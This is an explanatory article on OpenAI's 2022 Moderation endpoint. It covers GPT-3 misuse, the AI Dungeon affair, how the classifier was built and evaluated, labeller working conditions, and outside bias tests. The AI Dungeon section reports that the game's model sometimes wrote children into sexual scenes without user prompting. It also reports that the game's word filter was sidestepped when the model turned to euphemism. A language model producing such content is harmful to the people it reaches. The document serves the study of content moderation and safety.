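# OpenAI's 2022 Moderation endpoint and the lessons of GPT-3 misuse

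## How GPT-3 was misused and what OpenAI did about it, 2020 to 2022

The Moderation endpoint is a free online service that checks whether text is sexual, hateful or violent, or promotes self-harm. OpenAI opened it to software developers on 10 August 2022 as part of its API (application programming interface), through which other companies' programs use OpenAI's models. A developer's program sends in text, and the endpoint returns a number for each category and a true-or-false flag. The developer then decides whether to block the text, show a warning, pass it to a human reviewer or do nothing.

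The Moderation endpoint uses a classifier, which assigns text to categories, whereas a model such as GPT-3 writes new text. The classifier gives the text a score between 0 and 1 for each category and flags the text when a score passes a set threshold. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), in which OpenAI staff describe the classifier, discusses the sentence "I will kill you". Suppose it scores 0.8 for violence and the threshold is 0.5. The classifier flags the sentence, which is the right result if someone has sent it to a former partner. If a villain says it in a novel, the flag is a false positive, because the text is acceptable (over-moderation). A developer could raise the threshold to 0.9 to allow the line in the novel, but that would also let the real threat through, which is a false negative (under-moderation).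 No threshold can separate the two cases as long as the classifier sees only the sentence. The paper labels the sentence as violence and concedes that it may be unobjectionable in fiction. This matters because the best-documented trouble with GPT-3 arose in fiction.

### The API and the first content filter

OpenAI opened its API on 11 June 2020, as a private trial, to let outside developers build products on GPT-3. OpenAI (2020) said it was selling access partly to raise revenue and partly to learn from real use. Developers had to pass a review before their applications went live, and OpenAI promised to cut off anyone using the API for harassment, spam, radicalization, deliberate deception or astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign). It was most wary of open-ended applications, which let users generate large amounts of text from any prompt. Its suggested safeguards included limits on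 the length of text, active monitoring, a human in the loop and content filtering.

OpenAI's filter was crude by later standards. In *How does the content filter work?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, Giada asked whether it relied on a blacklist or on sentiment analysis. Joey, answering for OpenAI, said only that it sorted text into safe, sensitive or unsafe and that OpenAI had built it to err on the side of caution, which meant preferring false positives to false negatives. The three labels formed a single scale, so developers could not tell from an unsafe label whether the problem was sex, hatred or something else.

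Another forum thread, *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names*, shows how this worked in practice. The filter returned a digit, with 2 meaning unsafe, and the logarithm of the probability it gave to that digit. In OpenAI's sample code, a 2 counted only if its probability was at least about 70%; otherwise the program used whichever of 0 and 1 was more probable. Osho had generated a list of animals (bee, mouse, duck, chicken and so on) and got a 2 that cleared the threshold by less than 0.05 percentage points. Joey, OpenAI's representative, read the rule backwards and first replied that the text was fine, and another user pointed out that a higher value meant more danger. One list can't establish an error rate, but this one is an example of the false positives a cautious filter tends to produce, and the exchange shows that even OpenAI's representative found the score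 hard to read.

### AI Dungeon

OpenAI's best-known customer in this period was Latitude, a Utah startup that makes the text adventure game AI Dungeon. The game is very open-ended. The player types what a character does or says, and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude launched it in December 2019 on an earlier OpenAI model and moved it to GPT-3 in July 2020. Nick Walton, Latitude's co-founder, told Utah Business that makers of ordinary games start with nothing and program each possibility, while makers of AI games start with everything possible and have to work out how to add constraints.

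According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI required most customers to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but made an exception for Latitude, whose game it was also featuring in its marketing. The exempted game was the type of application that OpenAI considered riskiest. Latitude offered a "safe mode" that screened out certain words, but some players found that it improved the erotic writing because the model turned to euphemism. From the game's early months, players had also noticed, and posted publicly, that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes.

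In April 2021, a new monitoring system at OpenAI detected AI Dungeon players whose prompts led the game to generate stories of sexual encounters involving children. OpenAI told Latitude, the game's developer, to act immediately. In *OpenAI and Filters*, a later apology to players, Latitude gives a slightly different order of events, writing that it became aware of such stories in early 2021 and itself opened the conversation with OpenAI.

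Latitude switched on its own filter on 26 April without warning and explained it the next day. Players soon complained that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop", presumably because the filter reacted to any low age, even an object's. The filter could ban players automatically, and it banned some by mistake. In its apology, Latitude called the filter rushed and poorly executed. Staff also read private stories, which angered players more than the filter did, and Latitude ended the practice in August 2021. Players were also blamed for prohibited scenes that the game sometimes wrote unprompted because of unsafe data. Members of the game's community found unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to adapt the model to the game. After they reported it, Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, and on further review it concluded that OpenAI's underlying model contained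 unsafe data too.

The two companies also disagree about what OpenAI demanded. An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that Latitude now had to use OpenAI's filtering technology. AI Dungeon's makers recall that they could either build their own filter in a very short time or adopt OpenAI's, which they thought too restrictive for a game because it blocked sex and fantasy violence. Each account comes from an interested party, and they could both be true if they describe different weeks. In either case, OpenAI could not offer a filter that blocked sexual content about children but allowed fantasy violence.

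The share of the game's stories that were sexual is uncertain. The only published count comes from a player who exploited a security flaw that exposed every story in the game. Latitude dates the intrusion to between 15 and 19 April in AI Dungeon's *2021 API Vulnerability*. The player analysed 188,000 adventures and found that 31% contained words suggesting they were sexually explicit. That count does not separate stories about children from stories about adults, and a word search will flag some innocent stories and miss some explicit ones.

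Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team at the time, described the episode in an October 2025 New York Times essay, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. Adler does not name the customer, but the details match AI Dungeon. He describes a role-playing game whose stories turned to sexual fantasy, including encounters with children and violent abductions, sometimes led by the user and sometimes by the model. He cites an analysis that found more than 30% of conversations "explicitly lewd", though this may well be the same player's count rather than a second measurement. According to Adler, OpenAI's staff debated user freedom for months, then prohibited erotic uses altogether because "we lacked tools to manage erotic usage safely."

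OpenAI's announcement that it was abolishing the GPT-3 waiting list on 18 November 2021 supports this. The company also said it was prohibiting some types of content, including adult content, where its system could not reliably tell harmful from acceptable use (OpenAI, 2021). It was testing "targeted filters" for specific categories with some customers. Adler now emphasizes the intensity of users' attachment to chatbots, but the essay is an argument about ChatGPT in 2025 and may give that concern more weight than it had at the time.

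### The March 2022 post

On 3 March 2022 OpenAI published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, an account of two years of selling access to its models. Since GPT-2 in 2019, its staff had worried most about influence operations, which are organized campaigns to spread political disinformation. But OpenAI had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, some of which it had not foreseen or had thought would be rare. It gave two examples, spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies, but did not say how common either was. OpenAI wrote that it was exploring ways to share statistics on such incidents that year.

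OpenAI had based one safeguard on the mistaken forecast. Past influence operations had employed people to write long misleading articles, so OpenAI capped the length of the text its models would produce. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on violations of its policies. OpenAI came to suspect that short texts that boost or spread misleading content might be the bigger danger. This is perhaps the most convincing of the lessons, because experience overturned a specific measure.

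The post is equally critical of the academic benchmarks (standard test sets) OpenAI had been using to check its models. Some were too narrow, such as those measuring only gender bias about occupations, while others were too broad and grouped every kind of harm as "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions, although the risk lies in what a model writes freely. The prompts often looked nothing like those of real users. Benchmarks also tended to leave out content that OpenAI had found to accompany misuse, such as erotica. That example is unsurprising after AI Dungeon, which the post does not mention.

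OpenAI responded by developing new measures of toxicity and its own classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. It was already using the classifiers to remove such material from the training data for new models, and it planned to release new evaluation datasets "soon". It also admitted that its staff had at first treated GPT-3 as an internal research artifact, and so had filtered toxic text out of the model's training data less aggressively than they might have, which fits Latitude's complaint about the underlying model. It said they had also been slow to deal with some kinds of misuse for which they had no clear policy. OpenAI acknowledged that filtering by classifier can introduce harmful biases, a problem that outside researchers later found in the endpoint.

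### The launch in August 2022

Five months later OpenAI replaced the content filter with the Moderation endpoint. Instead of a single rating from safe to unsafe, developers now got separate scores for categories such as violence and sexual content, so a game developer could in principle allow the first and block the second. OpenAI presented the endpoint as faster and more accurate, and said it would save developers from building their own classifiers. Its example customer was Inworld, a company that makes AI characters for virtual worlds and used the endpoint to keep their lines suitable for the audience. OpenAI released a labelled dataset and the paper by Markov and colleagues alongside the endpoint.

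The current version of the launch post offers free moderation of everything generated through the OpenAI API and excludes text from elsewhere. The original terms seem to have been looser. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI improves its AI-powered content filter and makes it free to use* (2022), published on launch day, reports that developers paid a fee to check text from outside the API. It also names a second customer, the anonymous messaging app NGL, which was screening teenagers' messages for bullying and hateful language. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI Releases New & Improved GPT-Based Moderation Tools*, dated the following day, likewise describes paid outside use as a trial, and adds that OpenAI required many applications built on its API to use the endpoint. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI withdrew the paid option and edited the post.

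### Whether the lessons led to the endpoint

The best evidence for a connection is the passage on in-house classifiers. Its five categories are the five top-level categories of the classifier that Markov and colleagues describe, although OpenAI held harassment back from the endpoint at launch for further work. Sandhini Agarwal, Tyna Eloundou and Steven Adler also co-wrote both the March 2022 post and the paper. The post's acknowledgments include Lilian Weng, one of the paper's lead authors, and the paper's include Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger, who co-wrote the post. Adler had also run product safety during the AI Dungeon affair. At least some of that experience very likely influenced the design.

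Markov and colleagues argue that a classifier built from academic datasets would do badly on real traffic because both the text and the definitions differ, which is close to the complaint about benchmarks in March. Their classifier also gives sexual content involving minors a separate score, which OpenAI and Latitude had lacked in April 2021. This is only weak evidence of AI Dungeon's influence, since any company moderating text at scale would want such a category.

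Still, OpenAI did not explicitly link the endpoint to its March 2022 post. The launch post does not mention the March post, and the paper does not cite it. The categories may match simply because both later documents followed company policy, since hate, harassment, violence, self-harm and adult content were all on the list of prohibited content that OpenAI published in November 2021. The dataset released in August only partly matches the promise made in March, which was for data to measure the safety of OpenAI's language models, because it is for testing classifiers.

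The order of events is also evidence against treating the post as the origin of the product. OpenAI was testing targeted filters by November 2021. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 450*, workers in Nairobi began labelling graphic sexual and violent text for OpenAI's moderation classifiers that same month and delivered the last of it in March 2022. Perrigo (2023) revealed this work in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. Markov and colleagues mention outside data vendors without naming them, so it is unclear how much of the Nairobi data went into the endpoint. But the labelling project means that the classifiers were well under way when the post appeared. The post reported progress on them, and if anything prompted the work, it was the experience of 2020 and 2021.

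OpenAI also had business reasons. VentureBeat reported that by March 2021, before the waiting list ended, GPT-3 was running in more than 300 applications and producing 4.5 billion words a day, far more than any staff could read. The paper's introduction mentions sensitive markets such as education and customers who want to reduce the risk to their brands. The launch post also mentions education. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, Karen Hao, a journalist who interviewed workers in Kenya, says OpenAI wanted a filter because it was expanding commercially and feared a public relations crisis if its models spewed hate at millions of users. The short-lived paid service also suggests a business motive, since teenagers' messages on NGL had nothing to do with GPT-3.

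These motives are difficult to separate, and there may be little point in trying. A model that wrote sexual scenes about children was both a danger and a commercial liability, and OpenAI could hardly open GPT-3 to everyone without some automatic way to catch such scenes. It is more useful to compare the misuse that OpenAI reported with what the endpoint can detect. Racist role-play falls under hateful content, and the AI Dungeon stories fall under sexual content involving minors. Medical spam, the other surprise in the March 2022 post, falls under none of the endpoint's categories, and neither do political manipulation, deception and malware, all of which OpenAI had banned in November 2021. The endpoint addressed the misuse that can be recognized from the wording of a text. An advertisement for a worthless pill may contain nothing offensive, and whether it is spam depends on who sends it,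 how often, and whether the pill works.

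## How OpenAI built and tested the classifier

A classifier of undesired text needs clear definitions and many examples that people have labelled consistently. Markov and colleagues devote far more of their paper to labelling than to the model.

### Categories and model

The taxonomy (the list of categories and their definitions) has five top-level categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. OpenAI graded the first three by severity. The grades for hateful content, for example, run from acceptable neutral mentions of a group, through derogatory stereotypes, to threats. According to the paper, these grades reduced disagreement among the people labelling the text.

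The classifier gives eight scores. Five are for the top-level categories, including harassment, and the other three are for sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and extremely graphic violence. At launch, developers got every score except harassment. The taxonomy grades ordinary erotica and depictions of illegal sexual acts between adults separately, but the classifier gives them a single sexual score, so the score would be little help to a developer who wanted to allow only ordinary erotica.

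The model is a small GPT. A GPT normally ends in a layer that uses its internal representation of a text to predict the next word. OpenAI replaced that layer with eight small networks, called heads, which each use the same representation to produce a score for one category. OpenAI found that separate heads needed fewer parameters than a single deeper network with eight outputs and caused less interference between categories.

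OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced a newer type of moderation model, explains that a classifier like this one never receives the written policy. The classifier has to infer the policy from labelled examples, so vague instructions to the labellers can cause errors, and changing the policy requires retraining.

### Finding text worth labelling

Public datasets mostly contained short passages from sources such as Twitter and Wikipedia. The texts in OpenAI's API traffic were much longer and often included few-shot prompts, which give the model worked examples before the real request. OpenAI therefore needed labelled text from its own API, but most of that traffic was harmless. In a random sample, only 3.4% of texts fell into any undesired category and 0.09% into self-harm, so labellers would have to read about 1,100 texts to find one about self-harm.

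OpenAI used active learning, which means that the current model helps choose the texts that people label next. In each round it took a large random batch of API traffic, masked personal information and scored the batch with its latest classifier. It then chose texts in three ways:

- at random, so that part of the training data still resembled real traffic;
- from those that scored above a threshold in some category, because they were likely to be undesired;
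- from those that scored closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

To test this method, OpenAI started with 6,000 labelled public examples and trained the classifier once with active learning and once with random selection. In each of three rounds, it scored 500,000 production texts and added about 2,000 of them to the training data. About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning were undesired, against 3.4% of the random ones, a difference too large to be chance. The gain ranged from 10-fold for sexual content involving minors to 22-fold for threatening hate. The 22-fold figure is less certain because it compares 0.67% with 0.03%, and if those percentages refer to the roughly 6,000 texts added in each run, 0.03% is only two texts.

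However, the method can miss new forms of abuse. Two of its three ways of selecting training data depend on the classifier's own scores, so new abuse that scored near zero could enter the data only through the random sample, where rare material seldom turns up.

### Checking the labels

OpenAI held regular sessions with its labellers to discuss borderline cases and rewrite the instructions. It also had its own staff audit the labels. For each category, auditors checked 10 texts that labellers had marked as undesired and 10 that the model rated as probably undesired. They used the first group to find false positives and the second to help find what labellers had missed. Random checks would have been nearly useless, because a labeller who marked everything acceptable would agree with the auditor about 97% of the time.

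OpenAI also used the classifier to find labelling mistakes in the training data. It split the data in half, trained a model on each half and used each model to score the other half. Auditors checked some of the texts where the model's prediction differed from the label. If more than 30% of the labels they checked were wrong, labellers reviewed all the texts with mismatches again.

### Synthetic examples and overfitted words

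OpenAI found few public examples of text about self-harm or graphic violence to start from, so it had GPT-3 write some. In one prompt, OpenAI requested a forum post about self-harm and specified the narrator, the time of the event and the writing level. The prompt required the word "camera" and banned the phrase "self-harm", presumably so that the classifier would not simply learn to spot that phrase. Later, OpenAI gave GPT-3 real examples from rare categories to imitate and sent the results to labellers. The classifier got worse when OpenAI added a large amount of GPT-3 text that people had not labelled.

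Other synthetic examples addressed bias. An early version of the classifier rated the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. OpenAI wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in either a group of people or an object such as "black blanket". It labeled the sentences about people as hateful and those about objects as safe. To classify both correctly, the classifier had to recognize the combination of a group and an insult rather than either alone.

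OpenAI also looked for words that had too much influence on the classifier's scores. Starting with a text that scored high, it removed words or parts of words until the score fell below 0.8. This cut the average text from 722 characters to 16, and about 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe. The other 3% showed that full stops contributed to scores and that the classifier performed poorly on misspellings, and some long fragments suggested that the model had memorized its training examples.

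The phrase "all immigrants" could trigger a hate prediction, probably because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful. Those examples came from HateCheck, a published set of test sentences for hate speech detectors, so HateCheck would not be a fully independent test of this classifier. Human testers found that the "#" sign also raised hate scores, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. OpenAI adjusted the training data in response but said the problems found in the word-removal test were only partly solved.

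### Adversarial training

OpenAI had plenty of labelled public text and unlabelled production text, and it wanted what the classifier learned from one to carry over to the other. It used domain adversarial training, which adds a second network, called a critic, during training. The critic gives every text a number based on the model's internal representation, and it learns to make the average number for public text as different as possible from the average for production text. The difference is an estimate of how far apart the two sorts of text are. The rest of the model learns to minimize:

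classification loss + λ × the critic's estimate of the distance between public and production text

The classification loss measures errors on labelled examples. The second term penalizes the model for representing the two kinds of text differently, which pushes it to use features they share. OpenAI set λ to 0.01, which gave this penalty a small weight. OpenAI also kept the critic's weights between −0.01 and 0.01 so that the critic couldn't inflate the distance just by producing larger numbers.

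### Measuring success when the target is rare

Overall accuracy is misleading for rare categories. Suppose 300 of a million texts (0.03%) contain threatening hate, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It will find 270 real cases and raise 9,997 false alarms. Fewer than 3% of its flags will be right, although its accuracy is about 99%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise the share of correct flags to about 21%.

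Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of undesired texts that the classifier catches. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and reduces recall. OpenAI used a measure called AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall at every threshold. A perfect classifier scores 1, while random guessing scores about the base rate, which is 0.0003 in this example. Because AUPRC depends on the base rate, scores from test sets with different shares of undesired text are hard to compare.

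### Results on production text

OpenAI compared three sets of training data. The first had about 90,000 public examples, the second added 69,000 synthetic examples, and the third also added 60,000 labelled production texts. This table gives the AUPRC on production text, first without and then with adversarial training.

| Category | Public data | Plus synthetic | Plus production |
|---|---|---|---|
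| Sexual | .698 / .730 | .726 / .745 | .943 / .939 |
| Hate | .417 / .491 | .551 / .476 | .843 / .818 |
| Violence | .490 / .529 | .532 / .531 | .640 / .633 |
| Harassment | .258 / .369 | .326 / .356 | .453 / .482 |
| Self-harm | .063 / .281 | .086 / .296 | .621 / .632 |
| Sexual, minors | .592 / .759 | .779 / .777 | .911 / .936 |
| Threatening hate | .393 / .643 | .570 / .577 | .851 / .854 |
| Graphic violence | .165 / .453 | .093 / .507 | .443 / .533 |

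Without adversarial training, labelled production text raised scores the most in every category except sexual content involving minors, where synthetic examples helped more. The hate score rose from .417 to .551 with synthetic examples, then to .843 with production text. The self-harm score barely changed until OpenAI added production text. Adversarial training helped most when OpenAI had no labelled production text. It raised the self-harm score from .063 to .281 with public data, but only from .621 to .632 once OpenAI had added the synthetic examples and production text. At that stage, it also slightly lowered the scores for sexual content, hate and violence.

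These results support the complaint about academic benchmarks in OpenAI's March 2022 post. The post was about testing language models and this experiment was about training a classifier, but the mismatch is much the same. Differences in definitions can't explain all of it, because OpenAI's own labellers had labelled some of the public text. Part of the gain may come from having more data, since OpenAI did not report a comparison with 60,000 extra public examples. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled samples can still outperform its newer models, which work directly from a written policy.

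The exact scores deserve some caution. The production test set seems to be the set of about 5,500 texts that OpenAI used for the active learning experiment. At the rates found in random traffic, it would contain about five texts on self-harm and one or two with threatening hate. Either OpenAI added extra undesired text, which would make the scores higher than in live use, or the scores for the rarest categories depend on a handful of examples. OpenAI does not explain in the paper which of these is true.

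### Comparison with Perspective

OpenAI also compared its classifier with the Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective was a reasonable baseline. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) calls it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity and cites evidence that it detected hate speech better than academic models in real-world settings, though still poorly in absolute terms.

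| Test set and category | Perspective | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public test set: sexual* | .871 | .970 |
| OpenAI's public test set: hate | .691 | .797 |
| OpenAI's public test set: violence | .520 | .737 |
| OpenAI's public test set: harassment* | .390 | .619 |
| TweetEval: hate | .596 | .647 |
| TweetEval: offensive* | .792 | .702 |
| Stormfront: hate | .875 | .905 |
| Reddit: sexual* | .896 | .942 |
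| Jigsaw: identity hate | .664 | .689 |
| Jigsaw: insult | .881 | .855 |
| Jigsaw: obscene* | .950 | .835 |
| Jigsaw: threat* | .749 | .614 |
| Jigsaw: toxic* | .977 | .930 |

*OpenAI marked at least one of the two scores as resting on an approximate match between categories.

Each company's classifier did best on data labelled by its own definitions. OpenAI's scored higher than Jigsaw's in every comparable category on OpenAI's test set but lower in four of five on Jigsaw's test set, even though OpenAI had trained it on part of the Jigsaw data. The fairest comparisons are probably the hate tests from TweetEval, a collection of Twitter datasets, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. OpenAI's classifier scored higher on both, by .05 on TweetEval and .03 on Stormfront. The Stormfront set has only 478 samples, so its small margin is weak evidence.

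Some of the larger margins partly reflect how OpenAI matched its categories to Perspective's. It compared its violence score with Perspective's threat score, which does not cover graphic violence. For sexual content, it used the highest of Perspective's scores for explicitness, profanity and flirtation, so plain swearing could count as sexual. Hartmann and colleagues also point out that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text. This would have put it at a disadvantage on any longer samples.

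The comparison probably can't be repeated exactly, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every change. A later version reclassified about 10,000 prompts in one well-known dataset from toxic to non-toxic. Perspective is still running, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day.

Outsiders cannot check the production results either, because OpenAI kept the text private for legal and privacy reasons. It did release the test set, *Evaluation dataset for the paper "A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection"* (2022), which contains 1,680 samples, some without labels for every category. The samples come from web pages and language models, so they are no substitute for real API traffic. OpenAI was still using the set in October 2025, when both of its newer moderation models scored 82.9% on F1, which combines precision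 and recall at a single threshold.

Markov and colleagues also acknowledge that only about 5% of the training text was in languages other than English, and that OpenAI had not rigorously tested the classifier on those languages. They add that much of the data came from an American context and that, despite the synthetic examples, the word "gay" could still raise the hate score and "her" could still raise the sexual score.

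### The people who labelled the text

According to the paper, counsellors vetted the labellers before they agreed to take part, OpenAI's vendors gave them access to mental health resources, and labellers could opt out at any time.

Perrigo's January 2023 investigation for TIME gives a much darker account of labelling work. The Nairobi workers who labelled text for OpenAI, employed by the outsourcing firm Sama, took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Three of them said they were expected to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had mentally scarred them and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama said therapists were available at any time.

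OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It said it had understood that workers could have individual counselling and refuse tasks without penalty. The paper's assurance is similar, so it may describe what OpenAI believed its vendors provided more than what workers experienced. OpenAI did know that the problem was serious, having called labellers' mental health "an industry-wide challenge" in a footnote to its March 2022 post.

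TIME does not tie the Kenyan work to the Moderation endpoint. OpenAI confirmed only that the workers had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which it later built into ChatGPT. The link to the endpoint is a fairly strong inference, because the timing fits and Sama's three teams covered sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, which correspond to three of the classifier's top-level categories. *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023), a Wall Street Journal podcast based on interviews with the workers, cites an unnamed OpenAI research paper in reporting that people had written some of the passages and AI systems had generated others. This fits the account by Markov and colleagues.

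According to one document that Perrigo reviewed, a Sama worker in March 2022 was labelling an explicit fictional story that began with a rape and later made the victim's consent ambiguous. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence, but the document contains no answer.

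## Outside tests on hate speech and on sentences about different groups

Outside researchers can test OpenAI's classifier by sending it any sentence and recording the scores, though they cannot inspect the classifier or its private training text. They have run two kinds of test.

One kind of outside test uses a dataset that people have already labelled. Researchers send every text to the endpoint and count how often its flags disagree with the labels. This produces error rates, although the labellers may have understood hate speech differently from OpenAI. This kind of test is a poor way to detect bias against a group. If a classifier makes more mistakes on comments about Muslims than on comments about Christians, it may be reacting to the word "Muslim", or the dataset's comments about Muslims may be harder to classify.

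A counterfactual test separates these explanations by changing only the group named in a sentence. In *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), five commercial services gave "Being Muslim is fun" an average toxicity score of 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" 0.36. Only one word differs, so it must account for the gap of 0.06. The test needs no labels, but without them it can't show which score is right. A gap also affects flagging only if the threshold falls between the two scores.

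### Error rates on labelled text

The five services were OpenAI's endpoint, Perspective, and products from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Hartmann and colleagues sent them more than five million queries. They ran their main tests in March and April 2024, repeated them in June and July with consistent results, and studied the causes of error until 18 August. They list OpenAI's model as text-moderation-001, but they probably tested a later version, because they list harassment among its categories and the endpoint had no harassment category at launch.

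They used four English datasets, which they describe as balanced between hateful and acceptable text. The table shows OpenAI's false positives as a share of the acceptable texts and its false negatives as a share of the hateful ones.

| Dataset | Type of text | False positives | False negatives | ROC AUC | Best rival's ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Long comments, open hate | 17.1% | 25.6% | .869 | .974 (Amazon) |
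| HateXplain | Short posts, open hate | 41.1% | 8.9% | .873 | .751 (Amazon) |
| SBIC | Real posts, implied hate | 9.0% | 53.4% | .811 | .739 (Perspective) |
| ToxiGen | Partly machine-written, implied hate | inconsistent | inconsistent | .872 | .829 (Perspective) |

ROC AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. It equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of hateful texts caught against the share of acceptable texts flagged at every threshold. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Unlike AUPRC, ROC AUC does not depend on the base rate.

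The published error rates for OpenAI's classifier on ToxiGen do not match its published accuracy. On balanced data, 5.6% false positives and 33.2% false negatives would give an accuracy of about 81%, but the paper gives 70.3%. The figures for the other four services are consistent. If OpenAI's accuracy and false positive rate are right, its classifier missed about 54% of the hateful sentences, similar to its miss rate on SBIC.

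OpenAI's classifier had the highest ROC AUC of the five on every dataset except Civil Comments, where Amazon's and Perspective did much better. Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, published Civil Comments, so Perspective may have had an advantage there.

The good ROC AUC on SBIC means that the classifier usually ranked hateful posts above acceptable ones, but 53.4% of the hateful posts still fell below the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but on HateXplain the classifier already flagged 41.1% of the acceptable posts. A developer whose users write text like that in both datasets can't solve both problems with a single threshold.

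These rates also come from unusually clean data. For Civil Comments and ToxiGen, the researchers kept only texts on which all annotators agreed, which removed the most disputed cases. Half of the text was hateful. At the Civil Comments error rates, about 81% of the classifier's flags would be correct if half the comments were hateful, but only about 4% would be correct if 1% were.

### What caused the errors

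Hartmann and colleagues estimated how much each word contributed to a wrong score by masking words and querying the services again. On ToxiGen, the words that contributed most to false positives from OpenAI's classifier included "gay", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". Pleasant words such as "lucky" and "health" contributed most to its failures to flag hateful sentences.

Two of the researchers then read a random 5% of the five services' errors on ToxiGen and HateXplain (928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives) and assigned each a cause. Of OpenAI's false positives, 15% were neutral sentences that only named a group. Another 13% contained a slur used without hatred, 12% described hateful events or ideas without endorsing them, and 6% were counter-speech, which quotes or answers hate to oppose it. In 10%, members of a group were reclaiming a slur, a higher share than for any other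 service. Of the hateful texts OpenAI's classifier missed, 19% only implied hatred and 12% referred to the group by a paraphrase or an unfamiliar name. Unusual spellings, a weakness OpenAI had found in its own testing, accounted for 2%.

In many cases, though, the coders did not agree that the classifier was wrong. They judged 10% of OpenAI's false positives to be hateful and were unsure about another 13%. Among the false negatives, they found no hate in 12% and were unsure about 18%. The published error rates therefore include some mistakes by the labellers. The true rates may not be lower, because nobody rechecked the texts on which the classifier and the label agreed, and some of those labels are presumably wrong too. Hate speech is also hard to judge consistently. The two coders' agreement was about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even after excluding cases that either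 was unsure about.

### Bias in the same five services

The labelled datasets gave contradictory results for the same group. On Civil Comments, OpenAI's classifier was worst at separating hateful from acceptable text when the text concerned LGBTQIA+ people, with a ROC AUC of .72. On HateXplain, it did best on that group, with .95. A fixed weakness in the classifier is unlikely to reverse between datasets, so most of the difference probably comes from the texts.

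For the counterfactual test, Hartmann and colleagues paired 34 neutral words for marginalized groups with words for dominant ones, such as "gay" with "straight" and "women" with "men". They made 25,738 sentence pairs from very short templates like "Being gay is great" and another 9,190 by swapping words in HateXplain posts. They subtracted the score of the sentence naming the marginalized group from the score of its counterpart, so a negative result means the sentence naming the marginalized group scored higher.

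Most results were negative. In every service and both sets of sentences, the bias was strongest for LGBTQIA+ terms. The word "gay" had a mean difference of −0.24. Terms for Latino people often scored lower than the matching terms for white people. OpenAI's classifier seemed the least biased of the five across groups and datasets.

Equal scores are the right standard for the neutral templates, since neither "Being gay is great" nor "Being straight is great" is hateful. OpenAI may have had an advantage on them, because it had trained its classifier on similar templates to reduce this kind of bias. The HateXplain pairs are a useful check on that, but swapping a word in a real post can change its meaning, and then there is no reason to expect equal scores. For example, one post complained that the Muslim world was cheating Christians, and the altered version complained that the Christian world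 was cheating Christians.

### Rozado's ranking of groups

A year earlier, the New Zealand researcher David Rozado had found large differences between groups. *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023), his brief for the Manhattan Institute, an American free-market think tank, describes a test of the endpoint in January 2023 but does not name a model version. Rozado combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 insulting sentences for each of 78 group names. Shorter and longer lists of adjectives gave similar results.

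Insults to disabled people had the highest average hate score, followed by insults to "Blacks" and gay people. Wealthy people came last, just below Republicans. Women ranked 21st and men 51st. Liberals scored higher than conservatives, and Democrats higher than Republicans, although all four were in the lower part of the ranking. Whether a sentence was about women or men explained about 8% of the variation in scores. The figure was 7% for ideological labels and 2% for party labels. Rozado describes sentences as flagged, but the charts show average scores, so the differences in how often sentences were flagged could be larger or smaller.

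In Rozado's reading, the classifier is often more protective of groups that the political left regards as disadvantaged. Rozado acknowledges that old, poor and uneducated people got little protection, and that the gap between the parties does not fit the pattern either, because few people see Democrats as a disadvantaged group.

Some other details fit the reading badly. "Blacks" came 2nd and "African Americans" 19th, although both names largely refer to the same people. "Non-disabled", "Whites" and "Straight people" all scored higher than "Poor people". The classifier seems to have reacted partly to vocabulary that is common in arguments about race, disability and sexuality, whichever group a word names. One would expect this if it had learned from hateful text on those subjects, and it resembles the bias that OpenAI had admitted for the word "gay". Such associations could also explain the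 party gap, but there is no direct evidence for that.

Definitions of hate speech usually cover traits such as race, religion and sex. Under such definitions, the 78 groups should not all score the same, and an insult to university graduates should score lower than an insult to Jews. Markov and colleagues define hateful content as abuse of "specific chosen groups" but do not list the groups. A rule based on traits would protect both women and men, so it cannot justify the gap between their scores. Defending that gap would require arguing that the same insult does more harm to a group that has suffered more discrimination. That argument does not work for Democrats and Republicans, so the party gap is the hardest of Rozado's results to defend, though it is also one of the smallest.

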